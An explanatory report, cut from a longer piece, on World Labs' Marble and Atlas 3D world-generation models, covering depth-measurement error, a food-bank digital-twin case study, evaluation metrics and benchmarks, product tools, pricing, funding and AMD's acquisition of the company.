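Invented details are harmless in that kind of therapy, because the dirty sink doesn't have to exist. They are a serious problem when a researcher wants to measure a real room, because software can only reconstruct what the pictures provide evidence for.

Parallax, which film crews use to make a background look real, also lets software measure distances. If someone photographs a kettle from two positions, its distance is

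Z = f b / d

Here f is again the focal length in pixels, b is the distance between the two camera positions, and d is how many pixels the kettle shifts between the pictures. In the earlier film example, the camera moved half a metre and a kettle two metres away shifted by 250 pixels. If the software misjudges that shift by one pixel, the distance it calculates changes by about 8 millimetres. An object 20 metres away shifts by only 25 pixels, so the same mistake changes its calculated distance by about 80 centimetres. The researcher can estimate this error in advance and reduce it by taking the pictures from positions farther apart.

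A single photograph has no shift between viewpoints to measure, so a model has to estimate distance using what kettles and kitchens usually look like. The estimate may be accurate, but the photograph alone isn't enough to confirm it. The photograph shows nothing of the inside of a closed cupboard. Marble could fill the cupboard with plates or jars, and both would be equally consistent with the photograph.

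When World Labs launched Marble, it said that several photos or a short video could produce worlds "inspired by real-world spaces", with "elements of the real-world space", but it didn't promise an accurate copy. Even that wording may be a little generous, since *HY-World 2.0* and *ABot-3DWorld 0*, both from competitors, report that Marble also changed things its input showed clearly. If they are right, researchers can't assume that even the photographed parts of a Marble room are accurate.

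Some competitors' methods also mix captured and generated material. The system in *ABot-3DWorld 0* uses the same software to build splats from real 360-degree footage and from AI-generated video. The team reports using it to reconstruct more than 100,000 square metres of real indoor and outdoor space. One step sharpens rendered views with an image generator that has been trained to restore missing structures. This can make a reconstruction look much better, but a historian examining a carved inscription would want to know which strokes the camera recorded and which the generator added.

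The same team has built a portal that could take a visitor from "today's Red Cliffs", a historic site in China, into the battle fought there about 1,800 years ago. The two worlds share a coordinate system, so the change looks seamless. The portal could be a good way to interest people in history, but a museum would still have to tell visitors that the present-day site can come from photographs, while the battle has to come from an artist, a historian or a model.

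### A food bank from a news video

The most detailed test of World Labs' models on a real place used a local television report. In *From Video to Digital Twin*, Mohapatra (2026), an independent researcher, wanted to build a digital twin of a food bank, here meaning a virtual copy that live data keeps up to date. Companies usually get the geometry for such a copy from laser scans or detailed drawings, which a car factory can afford more easily than a charity. Mohapatra instead started with an 18-minute news tour of a new Central Texas Food Bank building. Two people appear in almost every shot, and a graphic covers the bottom of the picture.

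Mohapatra didn't have access to the original Marble interface and used the "Marble 2" developer interface, whose generation function is named after Marble's successor, Atlas. So the results may not apply to the original Marble.

A program that looked for the sharpest frames picked six nearly identical shots of the presenters because their faces were in focus, so Mohapatra chose 20 frames by hand: eight of an aisle of pallet racks, six of a room where volunteers sort food, and six of the market where clients collect it. Mohapatra also drew boxes over the presenters so that the software would ignore them.

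For each frame, World Labs' model returned a camera pose, a depth map in metres, and a confidence score for each pixel. This cost 10 credits a frame, or 200 credits ($0.20) in total. Mohapatra's own software then placed the pixels in 3D space, kept the point with the highest confidence score in each one-centimetre cube, and turned each remaining point into a round splat of a single colour.

| Area | Frames | Splats |
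|---|---|---|
| Pallet-rack aisle | 8 | 270,423 |
| Sorting room | 6 | About 282,000 |
| Client market | 6 | About 195,000 |
| Total | 20 | About 747,000 |

The 20 US cents covered the camera poses and distances, but not Mohapatra's time or finished splat worlds like Marble's. Even so, it is a very low price for usable geometry from footage that nobody had shot for that purpose.

The resulting scenes are partial shells. In the aisle, a viewer can recognise red racks, a wrapped pallet and a donation bin where the camera pointed. Holes remain where the presenters stood, and the rest of the aisle is empty. From farther away, the scenes break into fragments. They would make poor film sets, but the holes are useful for documentation because they show which areas the footage did not capture.

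#### The failed attempts to fill the gaps

Mohapatra also asked World Labs' model twice to generate what the video hadn't shown, each time requesting a ring of eight new views around the aisle. The first request placed all eight cameras at one point, and the second spread them around a ring with a radius of 0.6 metres. Both failed on World Labs' side with an error message that gave no reason. Mohapatra stopped because it wasn't clear whether World Labs charged for failed requests. At 50 credits a view, the two could have cost up to 800 credits, four times as much as the successful part of the work.

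Two failures are too few to estimate how often the service fails, and both happened in October 2026, before World Labs' general release of Atlas. But because of them, the study has no evidence about invented regions.

To show a whole building, Mohapatra designed one in Blender with a script. It measures 26 by 20 metres plus a kitchen annex. The volume of food in the model comes from published figures for a far larger facility, of 135,000 square feet, and the temperatures and forklift movements are simulated. Mohapatra lists where each part came from and keeps the designed building separate from the captured areas. He recommends marking any generated regions in the same way, for example with a label on each splat. World Labs' depth maps already come with confidence scores, so such labels seem feasible, though a high score wouldn't prove that a distance was right.

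#### The unchecked scale

Mohapatra concludes that the observed parts were reproduced "at metric scale", but nobody compared the model's distances with a survey of the building. The main check was that the lowest visible beam in the aisle was about 0.4 metres above the camera in the model. If the camera was 1.5 metres above the floor, the beam would be at 1.9 metres, a plausible height for a pallet rack.

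This check would miss a large error. If the model's distances were a third too long, the real beam would be 0.3 metres above the camera and 1.8 metres above the floor, which is also plausible. A three-metre aisle in the model would really be only 2.25 metres wide, and a manager who used the model to choose a forklift might buy one that couldn't turn round. Mohapatra advises checking at least one known measurement before using the model for layout decisions. Measuring the width of one rack would catch an error that affects the whole scene equally, but not one that affects only part of it.

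### What the image-quality scores measure

The study also contains image-quality scores, but they are for splats that Mohapatra fitted to the video by the conventional method, without World Labs' models.

The main score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. It compares a rendered image with a real one, pixel by pixel:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀ (1 / MSE)

MSE is the average squared difference between the two images, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. If the typical difference is 0.1, the MSE is 0.01 and the PSNR is 20 decibels (dB). A higher PSNR is better, and a fall of 3 dB means the squared error has roughly doubled.

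A splat model can reproduce the frames it trained on and still look wrong from other viewpoints. Mohapatra therefore held back every eighth frame, trained on the rest, and rendered the scene from the camera poses of the held-back frames. The scores exclude pixels that the presenters or the broadcast graphic covered, which leaves about half of each frame.

Mohapatra repeated the training with only eight frames, the number World Labs' model had received for the aisle, to see how much the number of pictures matters. Another version left out two steps that clean up the space behind the presenters. One step fills that space with background from other frames, and the other deletes splats where people stood. The typical errors in the table are approximate conversions from PSNR.

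| Area and version | Training frames | Held-out frames | PSNR | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle | 64 | 9 | 21.2 dB | 9% |
| Aisle, few frames | 8 | 9 | 17.3 dB | 14% |
| Aisle, no clean-up | 64 | 9 | 23.6 dB | 7% |
| Market | 43 | 6 | 23.1 dB | 7% |
| Market, few frames | 8 | 6 | 17.7 dB | 13% |
| Market, no clean-up | 43 | 6 | 23.6 dB | 7% |

Cutting the training set to eight frames lowered the score by 3.8 dB in the aisle and 5.4 dB in the market, making the squared error about 2.4 and 3.5 times as large. Random variation is unlikely to explain the drop, since repeating the full training with different random choices changed the scores by no more than 0.13 dB. The real loss may be larger, because Mohapatra calculated the camera poses from all the frames, including the held-out ones, which someone with only eight pictures couldn't do.

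These losses explain why a company might want a model that has learned what rooms usually look like. With eight pictures, the conventional method has too little to work with, and a good guess could improve the result a lot. But the study can't show that World Labs' model does better than 17.3 dB, because Mohapatra hadn't saved its camera poses and would have had to pay to recover them. The World Labs version of the aisle looked much sparser than a conventional one, but the comparison was unfair to World Labs because the conventional version used 72 frames.

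The clean-up result shows that PSNR can be misleading. Cleaning turned streaks and dark fragments behind the presenters into a soft blur, which looked better but lowered the score by 2.5 dB in the aisle. The score reflected the damage that cleaning did to visible surfaces but not the change in the area it was meant to improve, because no frame showed what was really there.

PSNR can also be high for a place that doesn't exist. *ABot-3DWorld 0* reports scores of 34 to 35 dB for splats fitted to AI-generated videos, far above anything in the food bank study. The reference images came from those same videos, so the scores show that the videos were consistent enough to turn into 3D, not that any street in them resembles a real one.

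### How to test the regions no camera saw

Testing Marble's accuracy in unseen regions would require a real place that someone has measured completely, ideally with a laser scanner. The testers would then give Marble pictures of only part of it. To test the far side of the food bank's racks, for example, they would have to remove every video frame that shows it and make sure that no reflection in the remaining frames shows it. Holding back every eighth frame wouldn't work, because the frames on either side show almost the same surfaces.

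They would next line up Marble's world with the scan using only the surfaces visible in the supplied pictures. If they also used the hidden surfaces, Marble's guesses would look more accurate than they were. They should report any error in scale separately, since stretching the world to fit the scan would hide it.

PSNR would be a poor measure for the hidden parts, because it can give a higher score to a model that is never right than to one that is right half the time. Suppose a wall that Marble can't see is equally likely to be black or white. A model that always paints such walls grey is never right, but its average squared error is 0.25, which gives a PSNR of about 6 dB. A model that picks black or white at random is right half the time, but its average squared error is 0.5, or about 3 dB.

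Distances would be more informative, as long as testers measured them in both directions. Measuring from each generated surface to the nearest real one would reveal walls that Marble made up, and measuring from each real surface to the nearest generated one would reveal things it left out. A model that generated only a small, accurate patch of floor would score perfectly on the first measure but very poorly on the second.

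The results would also need comparison with a simple program, such as one that extends the visible walls and floor in straight lines. That program might do well in an ordinary corridor, and Marble would have to beat it to show that what Marble learned about buildings from its training data adds anything. The test should include many different places, preferably private ones, because a model's training data might include photographs of famous buildings.

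Generating each place several times would also help. If five runs put a hidden door in five different positions, a user knows not to rely on any of them. Even if all five agree, Marble may just tend to put doors in that position, so the user would still need the scan to confirm that the door is there.

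## Atlas, the model that succeeded Marble

Unlike Marble, Atlas has a technical report. World Labs posted it on a page dated 8 December 2026, about four weeks after releasing the model. In the report, World Labs argues that reconstructing a real place and inventing one are the same task with different amounts of evidence. A model given a hundred photographs of a kitchen has to invent very little, while a model given a one-sentence prompt has to invent almost everything. In both cases, the model has to produce views that agree with each other.

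### Pictures tied to cameras

Given a set of photographs, such as three of a kitchen, Atlas generates the picture that a camera would take from a new pose the user specifies. Atlas combines each photograph with its camera pose, and World Labs calls the resulting collection the spatial context. The photographs don't have to come from the same place. When World Labs placed pairs of unrelated images some distance apart, Atlas generated doorways and hallways to connect them.

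The model also needs information about the kind of camera that took each picture, because an ordinary photograph and a 360-degree panorama taken from the same spot look very different. World Labs developed a camera encoding called RICE that provides this information for any kind of camera, including those that don't follow the perspective of an ordinary lens.

A single picture also leaves the size of the scene unknown. An exact one-tenth-scale model of the kitchen would look the same as the real one from a tenth of the distance, until the camera moved. In the earlier film example, moving the camera half a metre sideways shifted a kettle by 250 pixels. The same move would shift the model kettle by 2,500 pixels, out of the picture. World Labs uses what it calls scale anchors to resolve this ambiguity.

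An image can have a time as well as a pose, so Atlas can handle moving scenes, which Marble can't. World Labs' engineers filmed people and objects in motion with three to five phones and action cameras. If Atlas keeps the time fixed and changes the pose, the viewer seems to fly around a frozen moment.

### How Atlas generates a view

Atlas starts each new picture as random noise and removes the noise in stages. It uses a method called rectified flow, which in its usual form mixes a training picture x with noise ε:

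x_t = (1 − t) x + t ε

As t goes from 0 to 1, the picture x is gradually replaced by noise ε. The network learns to estimate the direction from the picture to the noise, v = ε − x. To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise at t = 1 and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the estimated v until t reaches 0.

For example, suppose one value in the finished picture should be 0.8 and the noise starts it at −0.4. Then v is −1.2, and four steps of 0.25 take the value from −0.4 to −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. In practice, the network doesn't have the finished picture, so it estimates v again at every step from the noisy image and the context. More steps usually give a better picture but take longer. Atlas works on a compressed version of the image, which reduces computation.

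Atlas adds each finished view to the context for the next one, much as language models generate text one token at a time. Like them, it uses key-value caching, which means it processes each finished view once and keeps the results. Without caching, Atlas would have to process earlier views a total of 4,950 times (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 99) to generate a sequence of 100 views.

The final Atlas model has 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and was trained with a context of 128 views at 1280×720 pixels. That is 36 times as many pixels as one Marble panorama, although many of the views would overlap. World Labs says Atlas can produce a minute of video, which at 24 frames a second would be 1,440 frames, or about 11 times the training length. The user therefore has to choose reference images that matter for each part of the camera path. World Labs presents this as a way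 of giving directors more control.

The design also affects whether a world stays the same. World Labs says a scene remains consistent however often the user changes the camera path. This is easy to believe for places the context already shows. But a pantry behind a closed door could differ between two runs, because each run starts from different noise. To keep the same pantry, the user would have to keep a view of it in the context or convert the scene to a splat file.

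### Training with clean pictures

World Labs trains the network by adding noise to views and having it remove the noise. An existing method called diffusion forcing adds a different amount of noise to each view in a sequence, so the network learns to work from noisy earlier views. When someone uses the finished model, however, the earlier views are already clean.

World Labs avoids this mismatch with teacher forcing. The network receives two copies of the sequence, and each noisy view can use clean copies of everything before it. This roughly doubles the computing for each training step, which World Labs evidently considers worthwhile for the match with real use.

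Teacher forcing leaves another mismatch between training and generation. In training, the clean earlier views come from the dataset, but in a long generated video they come from Atlas itself and may contain mistakes. These mistakes can accumulate from view to view, as Parker-Holder and Fruchter described for Genie 3. This is a good reason to judge Atlas on long camera paths as well as single pictures.

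### Turning views into splats

World Labs trained Atlas mainly on images and video because they are much more abundant than pictures with accurate depth measurements. It then trained the model further on smaller depth datasets to make Atlas-3D, which predicts depth maps and Gaussian splats. Atlas-3D predicts depth in a single step, without the gradual denoising that generating pictures requires.

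Atlas makes a 3D world from one photograph by generating views from other positions, estimating their depth maps and combining them into a point cloud. It then fills the remaining gaps and converts the cloud into splats. The result is the same type of file that Marble produces, and a browser can display it without running Atlas again.

World Labs reports that training on images and on video both improved Atlas's explicit 3D predictions. This supports part of Sitzmann's argument against building AI around 3D formats, because Atlas learned much of what it needs from flat pictures. World Labs even writes in the technical report that "views are all you need for world modeling". But it also added splats as an output, so Atlas is close to a compromise between Sitzmann's position and the company's own case for 3D files.

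### What changed from Marble

| | Marble | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Published account of the method | User guides and API pages | Technical report |
| What it builds a world from | One panorama | A set of views with camera poses |
| Most photographs of one place | 8 | More than 100 |
| Control over the camera | After the world exists | Also while generating each view |
| Moving scenes | Only in enhanced video | Yes, as generated frames |
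| Explicit 3D output | Splats and meshes | Depth maps, point clouds and splats |

The change from one panorama to many views matters most for copying real places. Atlas can keep photographs of both the front and the back of a table in its context, while Marble's single panorama can show only one side. In one of World Labs' examples, Atlas produced an aerial view from a single ground-level photo of a garden and invented everything the photo didn't show. With a second photo, it showed the real neighbouring cottage but still invented the main house. With three photos, it showed the real garden, cottage and house.

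World Labs says that two or three images are typically enough for a faithful reconstruction, but that must depend heavily on the place. Three photographs can cover a garden and the fronts of two houses, but not every room inside. World Labs used up to 25 ground-level pictures for its flight over Stanford University's Main Quad, and many of the roofs it shows would have been invisible from the ground.

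Artists have learned little from the move from Marble to Atlas about whether World Labs trained either model on their work. In September, the company described Atlas's training data only as "a large diverse corpus of multimodal data".

### The camera-control test

World Labs published two sets of scores with the September announcement. For one set, it gave Atlas and five video models the same picture and a camera path with one to three movements, such as turning the camera or raising it on a crane. Outside raters then chose the video that followed the path better.

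| Rival | Share of votes for Atlas |
|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 75% |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 81% |
| Happy Horse 1.1 | 86% |
| FLUX 3 | 93% |
| Seedance 2.5 | 94% |

World Labs gave Atlas the path as exact camera positions but described it to the rival models in words. "Move left past the table" doesn't give a distance, so a rival could follow the instruction reasonably and still miss the intended path. World Labs acknowledges that better prompts might have helped some of the models, and says it used text because that is the most common way to describe camera movement.

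The result is good evidence that a film-maker with a precise shot in mind will get closer to it with Atlas than by describing it to an ordinary video model, but weak evidence that Atlas has a better grasp of space, because the rivals never received the numbers. A test against other models that accept camera paths directly, such as Nvidia's SANA-WM, would be much more informative. The raters judged only the camera movement, so a video with an ugly or changing kitchen could still win. World Labs didn't give the number of raters or trials.

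### The reconstruction test

For the other set of scores, World Labs gave Atlas and five specialist models some pictures of real or computer-made scenes, along with the camera poses. Each model had to place every pixel in space. World Labs measured the mistakes as absolute relative error, which is usually

AbsRel = average of |p̂ − p| / |p|

p is the true position of a point relative to the camera, and p̂ is the predicted one. Atlas's error averaged 2.53%, compared with 2.87% for the next model. For a point four metres from the camera, these errors would be about 10 and 11.5 centimetres.

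| Benchmark | Type of scene | Atlas | Second on average | Fourth on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTU | Small objects | 8.6 | 11.1 | 9.7 |
| ETH3D | Buildings and grounds | 9.3 | 18.7 | 11.4 |
| KITTI | Streets, filmed from a car | 60.0 | 60.2 | 101.4 |
| NRGBD | Computer-made rooms | 6.5 | 13.3 | 10.5 |
| 7-Scenes | Rooms | 37.8 | 39.3 | 45.2 |
| Tanks and Temples | Large objects and buildings | 42.4 | 42.4 | 40.2 |
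| ScanNet | Rooms | 12.4 | 15.7 | 36.6 |
| Average | | 25.3 | 28.7 | 36.4 |

Atlas had the lowest error on six of the seven benchmarks. On the seventh, Tanks and Temples, it tied with the runner-up, and the model that came fourth overall beat both. About two-thirds of Atlas's lead over the runner-up comes from ETH3D and NRGBD, while on KITTI the two models are nearly equal.

The errors also vary a lot between similar places. Both 7-Scenes and ScanNet contain ordinary rooms, but Atlas's error is three times as large on 7-Scenes. For a cupboard three metres away, the error would be about 4 centimetres on ScanNet and 11 centimetres on 7-Scenes. The average error may therefore not apply to a robotics team's own kitchen.

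The benchmark scores only the pixels in the supplied pictures, so it shows how well Atlas measures visible surfaces but not how accurately it generates hidden ones, such as the back of a cupboard.

### A warning about one rival's model

One of the specialist models in the comparison was VGGT-Ω, which Wang, Chen and colleagues introduced in *VGGT-Ω* (2026). A week after the Atlas announcement, VGGT-Ω's developers wrote on their code page, Facebook Research's *vggt-omega* (2026), that they had released a newly trained checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained model) on 8 September. They did this to check that others could reproduce their results and to "address a potential concern with the original checkpoint". They want future comparisons to use the new one.

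The notice doesn't specify the concern. A likely explanation is contamination, meaning that some test scenes ended up in the training data. The page still recommends the original model for everyday pictures but marks it "no benchmarking", which would make sense if only its benchmark scores were in doubt.

World Labs must have used an earlier checkpoint, because the new one didn't exist when World Labs published its results. If contamination improved VGGT-Ω's score, Atlas's true lead over it would be larger than the chart shows. But the retrained model could also do better or worse for other reasons, including its lower input resolution, so the comparison needs repeating.

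The same question applies to Atlas. A large collection of images and video from many sources could easily include scenes from well-known benchmarks, and World Labs didn't explain in September how it checked for them. It also didn't explain how it supplied the camera poses to VGGT-Ω. The standard example on the code page gives only pictures to VGGT-Ω, which estimates the poses itself. If World Labs ran it that way, Atlas had information that VGGT-Ω lacked.

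VGGT-Ω may still be the better choice for someone who only needs distances. Its main version has about a billion parameters and can process 100 pictures with a little over 13 GB of graphics memory, which some desktop cards have.

### Results in the technical report

The December report covers more tasks. Novel view synthesis means producing a picture from a position where no camera stood. World Labs says that Atlas beats earlier methods at this in nearly every setting tested, from many input pictures to very few. It also says that Atlas-3D outperforms models designed specially for 3D reconstruction, and that Atlas leads in both reconstructing and generating moving scenes.

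Novel view synthesis is closer to what Marble's users care about than the September reconstruction test, because it measures the quality of the finished picture. Testers can also compare the results with held-back photographs, as in the food bank study. But with very few input pictures, a sensible guess about a hidden corner can score badly just because the real corner looked different.

All of these comparisons come from World Labs, just as the tests that ranked Marble below rival systems came from the makers of those systems. World Labs is now part of the chipmaker AMD and plans to release Atlas's code and weights in early 2027. That would let other researchers rerun the tests, which they can't do with Marble. At two bytes per parameter, a common precision, the weights alone would take 28 GB of memory, more than most home graphics cards have.

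### The tools released in November

Atlas was available only to selected partners in September. The November release opened it through web apps and a developer interface, and World Labs lists five main uses:

| Tool | What it does | Nearest equivalent in Marble |
|---|---|---|
| Viewfinder | Builds a scene from photographs or generated images and renders camera paths | World creation and video export |
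| Chisel | Lays out a scene in rough shapes | The original Chisel |
| Splat-to-mesh conversion | Makes surfaces for games and interactive environments | Mesh export |
| Relighting | Changes the light on splats and manipulates them | None |
| Developer tools | Connect Atlas to other software, including Blender | World API |

Viewfinder is the biggest change for the user. In Marble, the user writes a prompt, waits about five minutes and receives a finished room. In Viewfinder, they move a virtual camera and add one view at a time, each with colour and depth. If one view of a kitchen looks wrong, they find out before building the rest of the room around it. But they also have more decisions to make, and a beginner who just wants a finished kitchen may prefer the single prompt.

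The relighting tool addresses the fixed shadows in Marble's splats. World Labs describes it as a way to "explore new ways to light and manipulate splats", but hasn't published measurements of how well it removes old shadows.

### Frameboy, the real-time demonstration

World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026) presents a version of Atlas that generates pictures as the user explores. The demonstration opened on 5 November. Users choose a prepared scene and steer the camera, and computers in a data centre send back up to 15 frames a second. Viewfinder can also stream a user's own scene this way.

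Frameboy follows the design of RTFM, World Labs' frame-by-frame model from 2025. RTFM mostly filled in views between existing pictures. Atlas is much larger, was trained on far more data, and can start from a single image or a caption. For the invented scenes in Frameboy, Atlas first generates several views around the starting image and adds them to the context. Later frames can then match those views, which should keep the pantry from changing each time the visitor returns.

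World Labs argues that speed changes how people work. When each video takes several minutes, they have to plan every camera move carefully, but when the response is immediate, they can try an idea and drop it if it's bad. Pyae's finding that waiting discouraged Marble users from refining their worlds supports this.

Fifteen frames a second is still slow for a game, and slower than Genie 3's 24. If a player turns 90 degrees in a second, the picture jumps six degrees between frames. A splat file can run faster on the player's computer, and World Labs admits that Frameboy "is not cheap compared to local rendering methods". For now, Frameboy makes more sense for choosing camera angles than for publishing a game to thousands of players.

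World Labs describes Frameboy's controls only in terms of moving the camera. On the day the company announced Atlas, jcjohns (2026), commenting online on its behalf, placed Atlas between a renderer and a simulator, defining a simulator as a model that predicts how a world responds to actions. On that basis, Frameboy is a renderer. It can show a kitchen from the doorway, but nothing in World Labs' description suggests that a visitor can move the objects inside.

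### What "Marble 2" was

Mohapatra used the "Marble 2" developer interface in the food bank study. Its images2PosedRGBD function estimated camera poses and depth, and its atlasGenerate function generated new views.

These functions match what World Labs says Atlas does, and one of them has Atlas in its name. World Labs had also said in September that Atlas would power future versions of Marble. Marble 2 was therefore almost certainly an early developer interface to Atlas, and World Labs seems to have preferred the name Atlas by the November release. It is less clear whether every function ran the model that World Labs later described in the technical report.

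Marble 2 wasn't a direct replacement for the World API, because it returned separate views instead of a finished world. In October, estimating poses and depth for eight photographs and generating 24 more views would have cost 1,280 credits, or $1.28. That was about the price of a finished world from a text prompt through the World API, but the developer would still have had to join the views. Marble 2's interface did offer finer control, such as letting a developer mask people out of the pictures so that the model ignored them.

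The two interfaces were also accessed separately. Mohapatra's software could use the original Marble, but only with a "Marble v1 key", which his account didn't have. A dollar bought 1,000 credits on Marble 2 and 1,250 on the older interface, which also suggests that World Labs ran them as separate services.

### What became of Marble

World Labs doesn't appear to have announced that it is closing Marble or how long it will keep it running. Its November home page presents Atlas as the company's latest model and invites visitors to use the new tools. The page still has a "Build the future with Marble" banner at the bottom and a gallery of projects made with Marble, but neither is evidence that the old app still accepts new work.

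There is slightly more evidence about the World API. World Labs' (2026) announcement of its agreement to join AMD still linked developers to the original platform in late September, as did the Frameboy announcement in early November. By mid-November, the website's API link led to Atlas, though documentation for the older interface was still online that month. World Labs may therefore be steering new developers to Atlas while continuing to serve those who already have keys. That would also fit Mohapatra's experience, but one account without a key isn't enough to show that World Labs had stopped issuing them.

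World Labs hasn't publicly said whether a Marble subscription covers the Atlas apps, whether unused credits carry over, or whether worlds made in Marble will open in Viewfinder. Both models use splats, so moving a finished world should be technically feasible. Moving an unfinished Chisel layout may be harder if the new Chisel stores its shapes differently.

Customers who want to keep their worlds would be wise to export them now, including the panoramas and collider meshes. Spark can display an exported splat file without World Labs' servers. People with free accounts can't export, so they could lose their worlds if World Labs closed the app.

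## Prices, the $1 billion round and the sale to AMD

Exporting worlds was one of the main things people paid for in Marble. Rubloff's *World Labs Formally Launches Marble, A Generative World Model* describes a free plan and three paid plans at launch, which cost $20, $35 and $95 a month. The table combines Rubloff's description of the most expensive plan with the permissions in World Labs' later export guide.

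| Plan | Price a month | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Generating worlds, but not exporting them |
| Standard | $20 | Exporting splats, panoramas and collider meshes |
| Pro | $35 | Also high-quality meshes and commercial rights |
| Max | $95 | Also more credits and full editing access |

World Labs' guide includes commercial rights in the Pro plan, although Rubloff mentions them only for Max. Someone who wanted to sell a game set in a Marble world therefore needed at least Pro, at $35 a month or $420 for a full year. Standard subscribers could download the same splats but had no right to use them commercially.

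### What one world costs a subscriber

Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so the more worlds they make, the less each one costs. Through the World API, a standard world made from text costs $1.264. The last column of the next table shows how many worlds a subscriber would have to make in a month to match that price, though a plan's monthly credits may run out first.

| Plan | Cost per world at 5 a month | Cost per world at 10 a month | Worlds a month to match the API price |
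|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $4.00 | $2.00 | 16 |
| Pro | $7.00 | $3.50 | 28 |
| Max | $19.00 | $9.50 | 76 |

A regular user therefore pays a few dollars per world, though anyone who discards some pays more for each one they keep. A Pro subscriber who generates ten worlds in a month and keeps two pays $17.50 for each of the two. That is still cheap for a professional. An artist paid $50 an hour earns $17.50 in 21 minutes, so a studio that spends an afternoon repairing a Marble scene will pay far more for the repairs than for the scene.

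World Labs doesn't appear to have announced any change to the monthly fees, but an edit has cost three times as many credits since December 2025. In April 2026, Marble 1.1 improved the images without costing more than the original.

### The February 2026 round

World Labs had raised about $230 million by the time Marble launched. On 18 February 2026 it announced another $1 billion from investors including AMD and Nvidia, which make AI chips; Autodesk, which makes design software; the asset manager Fidelity; the investment and philanthropy organisation Emerson Collective; and Sea, a games and online shopping company based in Singapore. World Labs didn't name the other investors.

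World Labs didn't give a valuation. Deutscher (2026), in *AMD acquires world model developer World Labs for $8.2B*, puts it at $5 billion but doesn't specify whether that includes the $1 billion raised. If it does, the round's investors bought 20% of the company. If it doesn't, World Labs was worth $6 billion after the round, and they bought about 17%.

AMD and Nvidia had more than one reason to invest. AMD had already bought a stake in an earlier round. *Investing in World Labs* (2026), published in March by AMD's venture arm, describes World Labs as expanding its computing on AMD's Instinct processors, so some of AMD's investment may have been spent on its own chips. Nvidia could hope for the same, since World Labs had run its earlier frame-by-frame model on an Nvidia H100. Both chipmakers were also backing World Labs' competitors. SiliconANGLE's *World Labs closes $1B investment backed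 by Nvidia, AMD and Autodesk* (2026) reports that they had joined a $315 million round for Runway, another developer of world models, a few days earlier. A chipmaker that funds several companies in a field can gain from the field's demand for chips even if one company's product sells badly.

#### Autodesk's share

Autodesk invested $200 million, a fifth of the round. At the reported valuation, that bought between 3.3% and 4% of World Labs. The investment was meant to lead to a collaboration at what Autodesk called the "research and model level", starting with entertainment. Film and games companies use Autodesk's software to make visual effects and other assets, and Marble can do part of that work. SiliconANGLE cites a TechCrunch report that Autodesk might build World Labs' technology into its design and engineering tools.

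Little of this was visible by December 2026. World Labs' export guides cover Unreal, Unity, Blender and Houdini, none of which Autodesk makes, and none of the Atlas tools released in November was presented as a joint product. Research partnerships often take more than nine months to produce something customers can buy, so it is too early to call this one a failure. It is unclear whether AMD's purchase of World Labs changed the plan.

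### What World Labs did after raising the money

World Labs said it was building world models to "revolutionize storytelling, creativity, robotics, scientific discovery, and beyond". The table pairs each purpose with something the company did later in 2026 and notes any sign that the new money made it possible.

| Purpose | What followed | Link to the money |
|---|---|---|
| Storytelling | Atlas's tool for planning camera paths, November | Weak, since World Labs was already working with film-makers in 2025 |
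| Creativity | Marble 1.1 and 1.1 Plus, April | Weak, since they came out six weeks after the announcement |
| Robotics | The purchase of SceniX, July | Stronger, though World Labs didn't disclose the price |
| Scientific discovery | No dedicated product or case study | None |

The evidence is strongest for robotics. At the time of the round, SiliconANGLE found job advertisements for a specialist in 3D reconstruction and an engineer to work on simultaneous localisation and mapping, which robots use to work out where they are while mapping an unfamiliar place. Five months later World Labs bought SceniX, a robotics company. The round probably helped fund the hiring and the acquisition, but World Labs was already promoting Marble to robotics researchers in 2025, and it could have paid for SceniX partly or wholly in shares.

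World Labs probably raised most of the $1 billion to pay for computing. The Straits Times' *Nvidia rival AMD to buy industry pioneer’s AI start-up World Labs* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 staff in September, including the team from SceniX. Even if each employee cost $1 million a year, the money would have paid them for 14 years. Training a model of Atlas's size on a large collection of video would use it up much faster. However, World Labs hasn't published a breakdown, and it may have started work on Atlas before the round.

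### The sale to AMD

On 28 September 2026, a little over seven months after the funding announcement, AMD agreed to buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion in AMD shares. *AMD to acquire World Labs to advance AI compute* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the companies expected to complete the deal by the end of the year if regulators approved it. *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (EconoTimes, 2026) dates AMD's announcement of the completion to 16 November, seven weeks after the agreement and four days after the release of Atlas.

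*AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B* (Lilly, 2026) ranks the deal as AMD's second-largest acquisition. AMD's largest was Xilinx, a maker of customisable chips used in many robots, which it bought for about $50 billion in 2022.

Li had been chief executive of World Labs. At AMD she became executive vice president and chief scientist, reporting to the chief executive, Lisa Su. World Labs said that Johnson and Mildenhall would continue to lead its team with Li.

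#### AMD's reasons

AMD mainly argues that it can design better hardware if it understands how AI models are changing. Su told Bloomberg Television, in an interview quoted by The Straits Times, that knowing more about every part of a system helps a company build a better one. Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) reports that the World Labs team will keep developing models and also work with AMD's engineers, so that what the team learns can influence future chips and software.

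Atlas, for example, stores its earlier views, so it needs more memory for a longer camera path. Because chips take years to design, an engineer who can ask a colleague how much memory the next model will need has an advantage over one who has to wait for a competitor's technical report.

AMD also wants to offer customers AI models along with its chips. Nvidia already sells its chips with other equipment and services, and The Straits Times describes AMD as a distant second to it in AI processors. Nvidia had also recently agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about $13 billion. In *AMD agrees to buy World Labs to fill out its AI stack* (Singal, 2026), Shrish Pant of the research firm Gartner argues that AMD "can't win just by selling cheaper chips" and that World Labs makes it a supplier of everything from hardware to finished models. That seems too strong for a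 deal that brought in about 70 people and a small family of 3D models. According to the article's summary, the purchase should narrow Nvidia's lead only "a little".

Robotics gives AMD a more specific reason. Deutscher points out that AMD sells processors designed for robots, as well as the customisable chips it acquired with Xilinx. If simulation makes robots easier to train, AMD might sell more of both.

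#### World Labs' reasons

World Labs wanted more computing power and closer contact with hardware designers. Li told Bloomberg that the company's need for computing had increased with its ambition. In a post quoted by Dina (2026), Li wrote that "without having a focused hardware effort, AI is hobbled in efficiency".

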